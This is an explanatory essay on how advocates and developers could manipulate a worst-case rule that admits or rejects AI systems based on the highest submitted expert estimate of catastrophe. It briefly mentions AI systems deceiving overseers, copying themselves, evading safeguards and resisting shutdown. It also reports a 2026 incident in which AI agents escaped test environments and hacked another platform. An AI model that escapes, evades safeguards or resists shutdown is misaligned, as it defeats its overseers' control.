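# Strategic manipulation of worst-case AI risk verdicts through submitted estimates

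## How do submitted estimates become a worst-case verdict?

A worst-case rule is a way of deciding whether to allow an AI system when experts disagree about how dangerous it is. The decision-maker collects estimates of the probability of catastrophe from several experts and accepts the system if the highest estimate is within a fixed limit. The rule appeals to people who think even an unlikely disaster can be too large to gamble on. It also makes the outcome depend on one expert's estimate, and therefore on who gets to submit one.

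An *estimate* is the probability, or range of probabilities, of a defined catastrophe that a participant submits. The *admission procedure* is the set of rules for deciding whose estimates count, and the *upper bound* is the highest probability among the admitted estimates. The *tolerance limit* is the highest probability of catastrophe that the decision-maker will accept. The *verdict* is the resulting decision to accept or reject the AI system. An *advocate* is a participant who wants the system restricted, and a *developer* is the organisation that wants its system accepted. Neither term implies bad faith, since an advocate may fully believe an alarming estimate and a developer may have good reasons for objecting to it.

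### Why the estimates differ so widely

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale at issue, so experts have no past cases to count and must rely on judgement. Their estimates differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, mostly short-range and geopolitical ones. At the start, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1 per cent among the sceptics and 25 per cent among the concerned participants. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent.

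The institute recruited these people because they disagreed, so the ratio exaggerates the ordinary spread of opinion. But their selection does not so easily explain why they failed to converge. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views together, but one of the best they found would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Their disagreement came from their starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the record of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

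A larger exercise with less selected participants produced a narrower gap. In the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, 169 forecasters worked in teams and were rewarded for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median domain expert gave 3 per cent. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. For an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians rose to 2.13 and 12 per cent respectively.

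The newest expert figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the panel's median expert put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100. The institute also asked four frontier AI models a similar question. Their median was 0.47 per cent by 2030, 6 per cent by 2050 and 12.3 per cent by 2100, and their individual estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent.

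Individual researchers give much higher estimates. In *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) cites an estimate by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, of about a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, with no date. Klainerman also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 per cent within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

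Part of this spread arises because experts were asked different questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave 62 per cent to an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, but the same panel gave only 2 per cent to the death of a tenth of the world's population by that date. The median for the larger catastrophe by 2100 also depended on the pace of AI progress to 2030, at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to carry at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years. According to the study's announcement, *New paper*, a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which helps explain why these estimates are so far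 above 0.3 per cent by 2030.

Differences in wording don't fully explain the disagreement, because the sceptical and concerned groups of 2023 were answering the same question. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) attributes much of the remaining trouble to using a single probability for two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. Suppose someone must bet on a six-sided die after seeing only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, but the bettor also doesn't know what the other three faces show. One third is a sensible probability for a star, since one of the three visible faces has one. But the true chance could be as low as 1/6, if no hidden face has a star, or as high as 4/6, if they all do, and giving only "one third" hides that range.

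Lohn applies the point to AI by splitting an expert's opinion into three shares that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe *C*, certainty of no catastrophe *N*, and ignorance *I*. The stated probability is then *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves out ignorance. A sceptic with shares of 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5 reports 0.1 per cent. A concerned expert with shares of 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 reports 25 per cent. The two see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they do not know. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, not a finding about the actual groups, whose reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the case for catastrophe.

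Forecasters' track records so far give a decision-maker little help in choosing whom to listen to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both superforecasters and AI experts underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress, superforecasters by more. This is only a modest reason to discount the sceptics' low numbers, because a person can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right that AI will not kill everyone.

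### Keeping the whole set of probabilities

The average of 0.1 and 25 per cent is 12.55 per cent, which is close to neither group's view. A decision-maker who receives only that figure cannot tell whether it came from general agreement or from two groups with very different views. Some decision theorists therefore keep all the probabilities that the evidence leaves open and ask how each option would fare under each of them.

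The standard rule for choosing with such a set comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. For each option, work out the expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) under each probability in the set. Keep the lowest result. Then choose the option whose lowest result is highest, which is why the rule has the name *maxmin*. In symbols, an option *f* has the value

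J(*f*) = min { E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] : *p* ∈ *C* },

where *C* is now the set of probabilities, *u* measures how good an outcome is, and E*ₚ* is the expectation under the probability *p*.

The die example shows how maxmin valuation differs from ordinary betting. A ticket that pays £6 on a star has an expected value between £1 and £4, so its maxmin value is £1. A ticket that pays £6 on a blank has an expected value between £2 and £5, so its maxmin value is £2. Together the tickets are certain to pay £6, but their separate maxmin values add up to £3. No single probability of a star could produce both valuations. The £3 difference is how much a maxmin chooser marks the tickets down for not having seen the other three faces.

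*Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts maxmin with a less decisive rule, the unanimity test, by which one option beats another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. The unanimity test gives no verdict when some probabilities favor one option and some favor the other. Maxmin still gives a verdict then, and it tends to be the cautious one in the cases that concern a safety regulator.

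The worst-case rule for AI is a special case of maxmin. Suppose accepting a system brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it causes a catastrophe, while rejecting it brings zero. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, acceptance is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. This falls as *p* rises, so its lowest value comes from the highest probability in the set, and the decision-maker can ignore the rest. Acceptance is then at least as good as rejection exactly when this upper bound is no greater than the tolerance limit, *B*/(*B* + *L*). A limit of 0.1 per cent suits someone who regards the catastrophe as 999 times as bad as the benefit is good.

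The derivation assumes that rejecting a system is safe. If rejection carries its own risk of disaster (say, because a less careful rival fills the gap), the highest estimate is no longer enough to decide the verdict, and the decision-maker has to compare two worst cases. More important for manipulation, Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory assumes that the set *C* describes the decision-maker's own doubts, as revealed by the decision-maker's choices. Nobody else submits its members, so nobody can gain by misreporting one. A regulator who applies the formula to other people's estimates loses that protection against misreporting.

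### The policy argument, and current practice

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) makes the legal and political case for a rule of this kind. Tokson replies to critics who hold that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to justify restricting anyone. Governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities, Tokson points out, and waiting for precision is also a choice with consequences. Tokson argues that when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can quantify it well, policymakers should pick the policy with the best worst-case outcome, which for advanced AI means regulating now.

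Tokson's argument for precaution is reasonable, but it does not go as far as a pure worst-case rule. It relies on the claim that a majority of AI experts see a substantial risk, citing a survey in which most put extinction or its equivalent at 10 per cent or more. A pure worst-case rule would require precaution if just one admitted expert saw such a risk, even if everyone else on the panel thought that expert was mistaken. Someone could therefore accept Tokson's argument and still refuse to act on one expert's alarm.

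No regulator is known to apply a pure worst-case rule to AI. Tokson's argument is a proposal. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* described most AI governance frameworks in June 2026 as voluntary or based on general principles, with limited means of enforcement. Governments do sometimes restrict particular models. In the same month, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but it used an export-control directive rather than a worst-case rule.

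### Four steps from estimate to verdict

Any rule that turns submitted estimates into a verdict has to settle four matters, and a choice at each can change the result.

First, someone decides who may submit. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a close variant of the question to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject, and their median answer fell in the 40 to 60 per cent band. The wording and date differed slightly, but much of the gap probably comes from who answered.

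The next question is which submissions to admit. Irving's 50 per cent has no time horizon, and Williams's 70 per cent holds only if governments and companies do nothing. A procedure that required a defined event, a date and an unconditional probability would return both estimates for revision without judging either researcher. Admission could also depend on the reasoning behind an estimate or the credentials of its author, but these criteria leave much more room for dispute.

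The third step is to combine the remaining estimates. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a median of 5 per cent but a mean of 16.2 per cent, because a minority of high answers raises the mean but barely changes the median. The worst-case rule produces an even higher figure than the mean because it takes only the highest answer.

Finally, the decision-maker compares the result with the tolerance limit. This comparison makes sense only if both numbers refer to the same event over the same period. Published estimates mostly concern all future AI over decades, and every median for 2100 given above exceeds a limit of 0.1 per cent, except the 2023 sceptics' initial median, which equals it. A usable rule must be based on estimates for one system over a stated period, for which much smaller numbers are plausible.

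In a hypothetical panel, six experts estimate the probability that a particular system will cause a defined catastrophe while it is in use. The tolerance limit is 0.1 per cent.

| Admitted estimates (per cent) | Upper bound (per cent) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.08 | Accept |
| The same six, plus a seventh expert at 0.4 | 0.4 | Reject |
| The original six, after the seventh is struck out | 0.08 | Accept |

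The verdict changes twice, each time because of a decision about whether to admit one person, although the system and the six original experts' estimates stay the same. If the decision-maker had averaged the seven estimates, the result would have been about 0.08 per cent and the system would have passed. Under the worst-case rule, adding an estimate can only raise the upper bound or leave it unchanged, and removing one can only lower it or leave it unchanged. An advocate can therefore gain from adding estimates, and a developer from excluding them.

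An observer cannot tell from the figure of 0.4 per cent why the seventh expert chose it. It is five times the next-highest estimate, which may look suspicious, but a factor of five also separates the highest from the lowest of the four AI models that forecast catastrophe by 2050. Perhaps the expert believes the risk is 0.04 per cent and has multiplied it by ten to stop a system that seems reckless on other grounds. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that people make predictions to win attention, reputation or influence as well as to be accurate. Or perhaps the expert has found a fault that the other six missed, and 0.4 per cent is an honest and correct assessment of it. The developer's objection does not help to distinguish the two, since a company would ask for the estimate's removal in both cases. Keeping an exaggerated estimate would block a system that meets the limit,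 while removing a correct one would let through a system with four times the risk that the decision-maker was prepared to accept.

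## How can an advocate raise the upper bound?

The seventh expert on the example panel submitted 0.4 per cent, but 0.11 per cent would have produced the same verdict. Under the worst-case rule, any estimate above the tolerance limit determines the verdict, however many other experts there are and whatever they think. The advocate therefore does not need to know their estimates or change anyone's mind. Further estimates of 0.11 per cent would not raise the upper bound, so they help only if the developer gets the first one thrown out.

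An average is much harder to move. If the decision-maker averaged the estimates instead, one newcomer would have to submit about 0.54 per cent to raise the panel's average above the limit. If each newcomer submitted 0.11 per cent, it would take 44 of them.

The exaggeration can also be slight. Someone who believes the risk is 0.08 per cent has to overstate it by less than half to reach 0.11, and honest experts differ by far more than that. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, reports that the middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent. An advocate who knows the limit can exceed it and stay well within the range of respectable opinion. An outlier screen that rejected an estimate of 0.4 per cent would probably accept one of 0.11.

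### Widening the range

If experts may submit ranges, only the top of each range affects the verdict. Suppose an expert's best guess is 0.02 per cent, and the expert is 90 per cent sure that the right figure lies between about 0.005 and 0.09 per cent. With that range, the system passes. If the expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 99 per cent range for the same belief runs from about 0.002 to 0.2 per cent, and the system fails. Unless the admission procedure fixes the confidence level, each participant can choose the verdict in this way.

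But a wide range can be honest. In Lohn's die example, the true chance of a star lay between the share of certainty and that share plus the share of ignorance. The same arithmetic gives Lohn's sceptic, who reports 0.1 per cent, a range from 0.05 to 50.05 per cent. A worst-case rule that used whole ranges would reject almost anything on that sceptic's evidence.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 language models, each asked for a probability of extinction or similar disempowerment and a 90 per cent interval around it. More reasoning barely changed the models' estimates but widened their intervals, mostly upwards. If human experts behave similarly, a conscientious participant could raise the upper bound just by taking more care.

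### Recruiting a sincere expert

An advocate who would rather not exaggerate can find somebody who already holds an extreme view, so that nobody has to misreport their estimate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. These figures concern AI in general, but someone who thinks disaster nearly certain is likely to put the risk from a particular powerful system above 0.1 per cent.

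The advocate can also raise the upper bound by choosing who gives estimates. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience at the Harvard event on AI risk gave its high estimates before the event began, so the speakers cannot have caused them. Entry requirements that seem neutral can have a similar effect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Requiring panellists to know the safety literature may be reasonable, but it would probably raise the estimates.

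Even calling for a larger panel helps the advocate. Suppose one in twenty qualified experts sincerely puts a system's risk above the limit. For the same system, a panel of six chosen at random has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one of these experts, and a panel of fifty has a 92 per cent chance.

### Changing the question

An advocate can also leave every belief alone and change what the experts estimate. Suppose an expert thinks a system carries a 0.02 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, and that the risk is constant and independent from year to year. The probability of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is then

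1 − (1 − 0.0002)*ⁿ*.

For one year this is 0.02 per cent, well under the limit. For five years it is just under 0.1 per cent, and in the sixth year it exceeds the limit. Over ten years it is about 0.2 per cent, twice the limit, although the expert's views have not changed.

The ten-year risk depends on how the risk is assumed to change over time. If the expert is worried about a hidden flaw that would show up in the first year or not at all, the ten-year risk is still 0.02 per cent. If the system becomes more dangerous as more people depend on it, the ten-year risk could be well over 0.2 per cent.

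The longer period may be justified, since a system that people will use for ten years exposes them to ten years of risk. But it also brings ten years of benefit, and the tolerance limit should reflect that. The limit of 0.1 per cent came from *B*/(*B* + *L*), with the loss *L* at 999 times the benefit *B*. If *B* was one year's benefit, then ten years of use bring 10*B*, and the limit rises to about 1 per cent. The expert's 0.2 per cent is well below that, so lengthening the period changes the verdict only if the decision-maker forgets to recalculate the limit.

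An advocate can also raise the upper bound by broadening the definition of catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" generally covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for estimating its probability. An expert might give 0.04 per cent each to extinction, survival without control over the future, and a collapse from which people eventually recover. The system passes if only extinction counts, but fails if all three outcomes count, because they total 0.12 per cent. Including causes other than AI also inflates the figure. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a mean probability of 5 per cent in March 2026, and AI accounted for only about 3 points of that.

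If one participant answers a broader question than the rest, a careful decision-maker can notice and send the estimate back. If the advocate gets the question broadened for everybody, the effect is harder to notice because all the estimates rise together and none stands out. If the six original figures on the example panel were annual risks, asking for the risk over ten years instead would put three of them above the limit.

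The format of the answer can also greatly affect the estimate. In a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2 per cent. When the institute asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them examples such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 30 million. The examples may have pulled the answers down, and experts are probably less suggestible than the public. Even so, the gap is large enough to give an advocate who wants a higher upper bound a reason to push for percentages.

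The wording of a question may also affect who answers it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey of AI researchers after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. If other sceptics decline for the same reason, the survey's risk estimates will be too high even if every respondent is sincere.

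Finally, an advocate can split one scenario into several and add up the parts. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions that an autonomous system might deceive its overseers, copy itself, evade safeguards and resist being shut down. Suppose an expert gives 0.04 per cent to a catastrophe involving each of these. The sum is 0.16 per cent, which is over the limit. But one runaway system might do all four, and if the expert has the same catastrophe in mind each time, the total risk is only 0.04. Adding is correct only when no two of the scenarios can happen together. Otherwise the overlap has to come off:

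P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*).

Someone who wants a low number can do the reverse by describing a catastrophe as a chain of five steps and giving each a one-in-four chance, which multiplies to just under 0.1 per cent. The simplest precaution against both tactics is to ask for the overall probability as well as the breakdown, and to make the expert explain any mismatch.

### Can anyone check the estimate?

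Experience will take too long to reveal a modest exaggeration. To rule out an estimate of 0.11 per cent risk per system at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a regulator would have to approve about 2,700 comparable systems and see no catastrophe. For an estimate of 0.4 per cent, it would have to approve about 750. The worst-case rule also keeps a rejected system out of use, so an exaggeration that succeeds prevents the experience that might have refuted it.

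Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a shortage of data is only part of the problem. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers use past cases, but none resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Astronomers can calculate the risk of a giant asteroid from the physics of impacts and the frequency of small ones, but there is no comparable theory of AI development. That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster might support with a good record on other questions.

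Narayanan and Kapoor object to track records on mathematical grounds. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never reports less than 1 per cent. That forecaster exaggerates every risk below 1 per cent, sometimes by orders of magnitude. But only about one event in a hundred is that rare, and the penalty on each is tiny compared with the random variation in the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show which was better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

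Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. No expert on AI catastrophe will ever make that many, so the conclusion still holds. Evidence from actual forecasters also supports it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030.

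All this applies equally to low estimates. No reference class or theory supports an estimate of 0.001 per cent either. Nor do track records favour low estimates. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, while domain experts had given 24.6 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they set this aside because people use high estimates to argue for restricting others' freedom, so they think the burden of proof falls on high estimates. That is a defensible position on who should have to justify themselves, but it does not show that the risk is low. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the same uncertainty undermines its closing claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk.

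If a regulator excluded every estimate without a proven basis, it would exclude the estimates of all seven members of the example panel, and the verdict would depend on who bears the burden of proof. The system would pass under Narayanan and Kapoor's standard but fail if the developer had to demonstrate safety.

A decision-maker can still detect some exaggerations by asking for both the one-year and the ten-year risk, or by comparing an estimate with what the same expert has published elsewhere. These checks catch careless arithmetic and sudden changes of mind. An advocate who picks 0.11 per cent and sticks to it will pass them, and a penalty for false reports would do little to deter them because nobody could show that the report was false. Asking for reasons is a stronger check, since other experts can test a claimed fault in the system even when they cannot test the probability attached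 to it.

### Warnings from the developers themselves

High estimates come from people who develop AI as well as from people who want it restricted. In September 2026, according to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI, has given estimates as high as 20 per cent. If a developer's own staff have already given a high estimate, an advocate can use it instead of recruiting someone to provide one.

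Four nonprofits took this approach in court on 12 November 2026. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices, and asked for an order to stop the companies developing more advanced models, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they accuse the companies of assigning "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, and add that the companies are right. They cite a 25 per cent estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and warnings without numbers, such as Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

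Amodei's figure would be hard to use under a worst-case rule. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports it as a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and a three in four chance that it goes well. Since this leaves nothing in between, the bad outcomes may include some that fall far short of a catastrophe. The figure also does not refer to any particular system. The court will not apply a worst-case rule, and the plaintiffs also rely on harm they say has already happened, including a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments and hacked another company's platform.

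A developer's alarming estimate may not be sincere, even if it seems to go against the developer's interests. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's statement for either a blunder or "fear marketing" shortly before Anthropic's stock market flotation, meant to make the product seem impressive by making it frightening. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Altman, Amodei and Musk have all mentioned risks of roughly 10 to 25 per cent while continuing to build the technology. That doesn't prove they were exaggerating, since someone could believe such a figure and keep building because they expect rivals to go ahead anyway.

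None of these accusations is a documented case of strategic inflation, in which someone gives an estimate of AI catastrophe that they know is too high. The marketing charge against Anthropic is a guess about motive, and Axios itself notes that influential figures had voiced similar fears for years. Dietterich objects to the questions but does not accuse the respondents of lying. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest. They suggest that giving a high estimate has become a way for people who work on AI safety to signal commitment, but they offer no example of anyone who privately believed a lower one. The lack of a proven case is only weak reassurance, because exaggeration would be very hard to prove and no regulator is known to apply a pure worst-case rule to AI, so nobody has yet had the chance to win a verdict by exaggerating.

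### The case for listening to extreme estimates

A defender of the worst-case rule can reply that the rule is meant to give one alarming estimate this much power. If the seventh expert really has found a fault, averaging would dilute that expert's estimate with six from people who didn't know about it. The same defence applies to the outlying expert in the earthquake studies of nuclear sites, because nobody could assume that expert's high estimates were wrong.

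The expected losses from the two possible mistakes support this reply, at least for the estimate of 0.4 per cent. With *L* at 999 times *B*, rejecting a system whose true risk is 0.08 per cent forgoes an expected gain of about 0.2*B*. Accepting one whose true risk is 0.4 per cent brings an expected loss of about 3*B*, fifteen times as much. If those are the only two possibilities, the decision-maker should ignore the seventh expert only when at least 94 per cent sure that the lower figure is right, and mere suspicion about the expert's motives falls far short of justifying that confidence.

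The reply is much weaker for an estimate of 0.11 per cent. Accepting a system with that risk brings an expected loss of only about 0.1*B*, so to go ahead the decision-maker needs to be only one-third sure that the true figure is 0.08. Yet under the worst-case rule, 0.11 has the same effect on the verdict as 0.4, and a calculating advocate would choose 0.11.

The defence also cannot extend to everyone with an opinion. Answers to the 2023 survey of AI researchers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. A regulator who admitted all of those estimates would reject every system, safe or dangerous, so an expert who found a real fault would not change the result.

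## How can a developer lower the upper bound by discrediting dissenters?

A regulator cannot sensibly admit everyone's estimate, so somebody has to decide whose to leave out, and a developer has a strong interest in that decision. Only the highest estimate is worth attacking. Excluding the seventh expert on the example panel lowers the upper bound to the next-highest estimate and lets the system pass, but excluding any of the other six leaves the bound at 0.4 per cent.

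How much the developer gains depends on the gap between the top two estimates and on how many experts are above the tolerance limit. Suppose an eighth expert has submitted 0.11 per cent. Excluding the seventh lowers the upper bound to 0.11, but the system still fails, so the developer has to exclude the eighth as well. An advocate needs only one estimate above the limit to survive. If each attempt at exclusion has an independent, even chance of success, the developer succeeds half the time against one dissenter but only about 6 per cent of the time against four. The tactic therefore works best against a lone dissenter, yet the rule's defenders want to protect the one person who noticed what everybody else missed.

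The developer gains much less from discrediting a dissenter if the estimates are averaged. Without the seventh expert, the panel's average falls from about 0.08 to 0.03 per cent, and the system passes either way.

Excluding experts can also help a developer even when dissenters are not singled out. Suppose a regulator tries to keep the panel balanced by dismissing both its most alarmed and its most reassuring member. Removing the lowest estimate, 0.001 per cent, does not change the upper bound, but the bound falls enough to reverse the verdict once the estimate of 0.4 per cent is gone.

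A developer can challenge a dissenter's competence, allege bias, or demand evidence that only the developer holds. It can also press the regulator to adopt an entry test that dissenters will fail, and it can dismiss or isolate dissenters it employs. Most of the documented examples come from environmental regulation, where disputes over whose findings count began long before those over AI.

### Challenging competence

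The American paediatrician Herbert Needleman faced a challenge to his competence over his research on lead. In 1979 he and his colleagues published a study that compared children by the amount of lead in their baby teeth. None of the children had symptoms of lead poisoning, but the mean IQ of the high-lead group was more than 4 points lower, according to an obituary in Valley News (2017). The finding suggested that small amounts of lead were harmful and helped speed the removal of lead from petrol.

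In 1990 the US Department of Justice asked Needleman to take part in a suit against three lead polluters in Utah. Two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, were witnesses for the defence and spent two days examining his raw data. The case settled for $63 million. Ernhart and Scarr then accused Needleman of unscientific conduct, and a lawyer forwarded their complaint to the National Institutes of Health. *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* (Needleman, 1992) reports that the lawyer's firm had represented Ethyl Corporation and DuPont when they fought the regulation of lead additives.

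The accusers raised objections that any reviewer might raise, arguing that Needleman had not properly controlled for other influences on IQ, had selected the children in a biased way, and had run so many tests that some would show an effect by chance. They accused him of picking the data and the statistical model that made lead look worst, and said the effect on IQ would have disappeared if he had taken each child's age into account. Newsweek reported that they did not suspect him of inventing data. Both accusers had testified for the lead industry, and one had received research grants from it. But the philosopher of science Clark Glymour, who thought they were wrong about the methods, knew of no evidence that they were insincere.

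Needleman's university began an inquiry in October 1991. Its panel found no fraud, falsification or plagiarism, but would not rule out misrepresentation and recommended a full investigation. Needleman demanded an open hearing, with the support of the faculty and almost 400 scientists, and got one in April 1992. Scarr agreed at the hearing that she had grounds for suspicion but no specific charge of misconduct. In May, the hearing board unanimously found no evidence of misconduct. The federal Office of Research Integrity also cleared him, according to Valley News. The office cited errors, such as the lack of a representative sample, but did not find that they had influenced his conclusions.

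Other scientists could test the criticisms by reanalysing the data. Joel Schwartz of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Newsweek that he had added age to the analysis and found essentially the same results. Hugh Pitcher, who had also analysed the data at the EPA, said that the study's protocol gave the reasons for leaving children out and that the researchers had applied them before they knew the IQ scores. An estimate of AI catastrophe has no data set to reanalyse, so a charge that the expert's method is slanted could remain unresolved indefinitely.

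The complaint also came too late to affect lead policy. Schwartz said that the EPA no longer used the 1979 study, because newer research had found effects at lower levels. In a worst-case rule, this would be like having several other experts above the limit, so removing Needleman would not change the verdict, as it could if he were the only one.

Even an accusation that fails can be useful to a developer. Needleman told Goodman in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds* that he had "no original ideas" while his case was pending, and the university's process alone took seven months. If a regulator set aside every contested estimate until an inquiry ended, a developer could win approval in the meantime because of a charge that later failed. *Shooting the Messenger*, an article about research on attention deficit disorder that sides with the accused scientists, mentions a trial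 lawyer who sponsored a workshop promoting misconduct allegations as a weapon against unwelcome findings.

### Alleging bias

A critic can also object to the person rather than the work. In 2006 the EPA convened five outside experts to review deca, a widely used flame retardant, with the toxicologist Deborah Rice as chair. They submitted their report in February 2007. In May the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, wrote to the agency that Rice might not be impartial, partly because she had told Maine's legislature that deca was dangerous and should be phased out. The EPA dismissed Rice. In August it issued a revised report without her comments and stated that it had not considered them because of "the perception of a potential conflict of interest".

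This account comes from *The Case of Deborah Rice* by Needleman (2008), who discloses that he was Rice's friend. The industry group's complaint had some substance, because Rice had campaigned for a particular policy and a regulator might reasonably prefer a chair who had not. But as Congressman John Dingell pointed out, the group did not claim that she had any financial interest in the outcome. Experts who conclude that a product is dangerous often say so in public, and a regulator that treats this as bias will exclude people because they have already reached a view on the question it wants them to answer.

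Readers of the revised report learned that one reviewer was missing, but not what she had written, so they could not judge whether her comments would have mattered. Publishing the results with and without the disputed expert, as in the earthquake studies of nuclear sites, avoids that problem.

### Demanding evidence that only the developer holds

Most of the evidence about a particular system, such as internal test results and records of past incidents, belongs to its developer. If a regulator required every estimate to rest on such evidence, the rule would favour the developer's own staff, and outsiders would depend on the developer for access. For example, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, Associated Press, 2026) describes how the nonprofit evaluator METR published a detailed report on the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents after the company brought it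 in to investigate. An outsider who had not been invited would have had far less evidence.

In the lead dispute, the industry's research organisation asked Needleman for his original data. He refused because he expected its technicians to distort the data, although he shared it with other scientists. Critics could fairly complain that they couldn't check work they weren't allowed to see. The same complaint applies to a developer that calls an outsider's estimate uninformed while withholding the test results that would inform it.

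### Setting an entry test

An entry test can exclude many experts at once, even before anyone has submitted an estimate, which helps a developer with several dissenters to remove. On 31 October 2017, for example, EPA administrator Scott Pruitt barred holders of current EPA grants from all 22 of the agency's scientific advisory committees. Regulators like the EPA usually set entry tests, but developers can lobby for them.

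Pruitt's stated aim was independence. EPA's *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017) says that advisers should be free from anything that could interfere with their objectivity. The Daily Signal's *EPA Chief Scott Pruitt Bars Government-Funded Science Advisers From Panels* reports that, by the agency's calculations, members of three major committees had received about $77 million in EPA grants over three years while serving. The concern is reasonable, because a scientist who depends on an agency for money may hesitate to contradict it.

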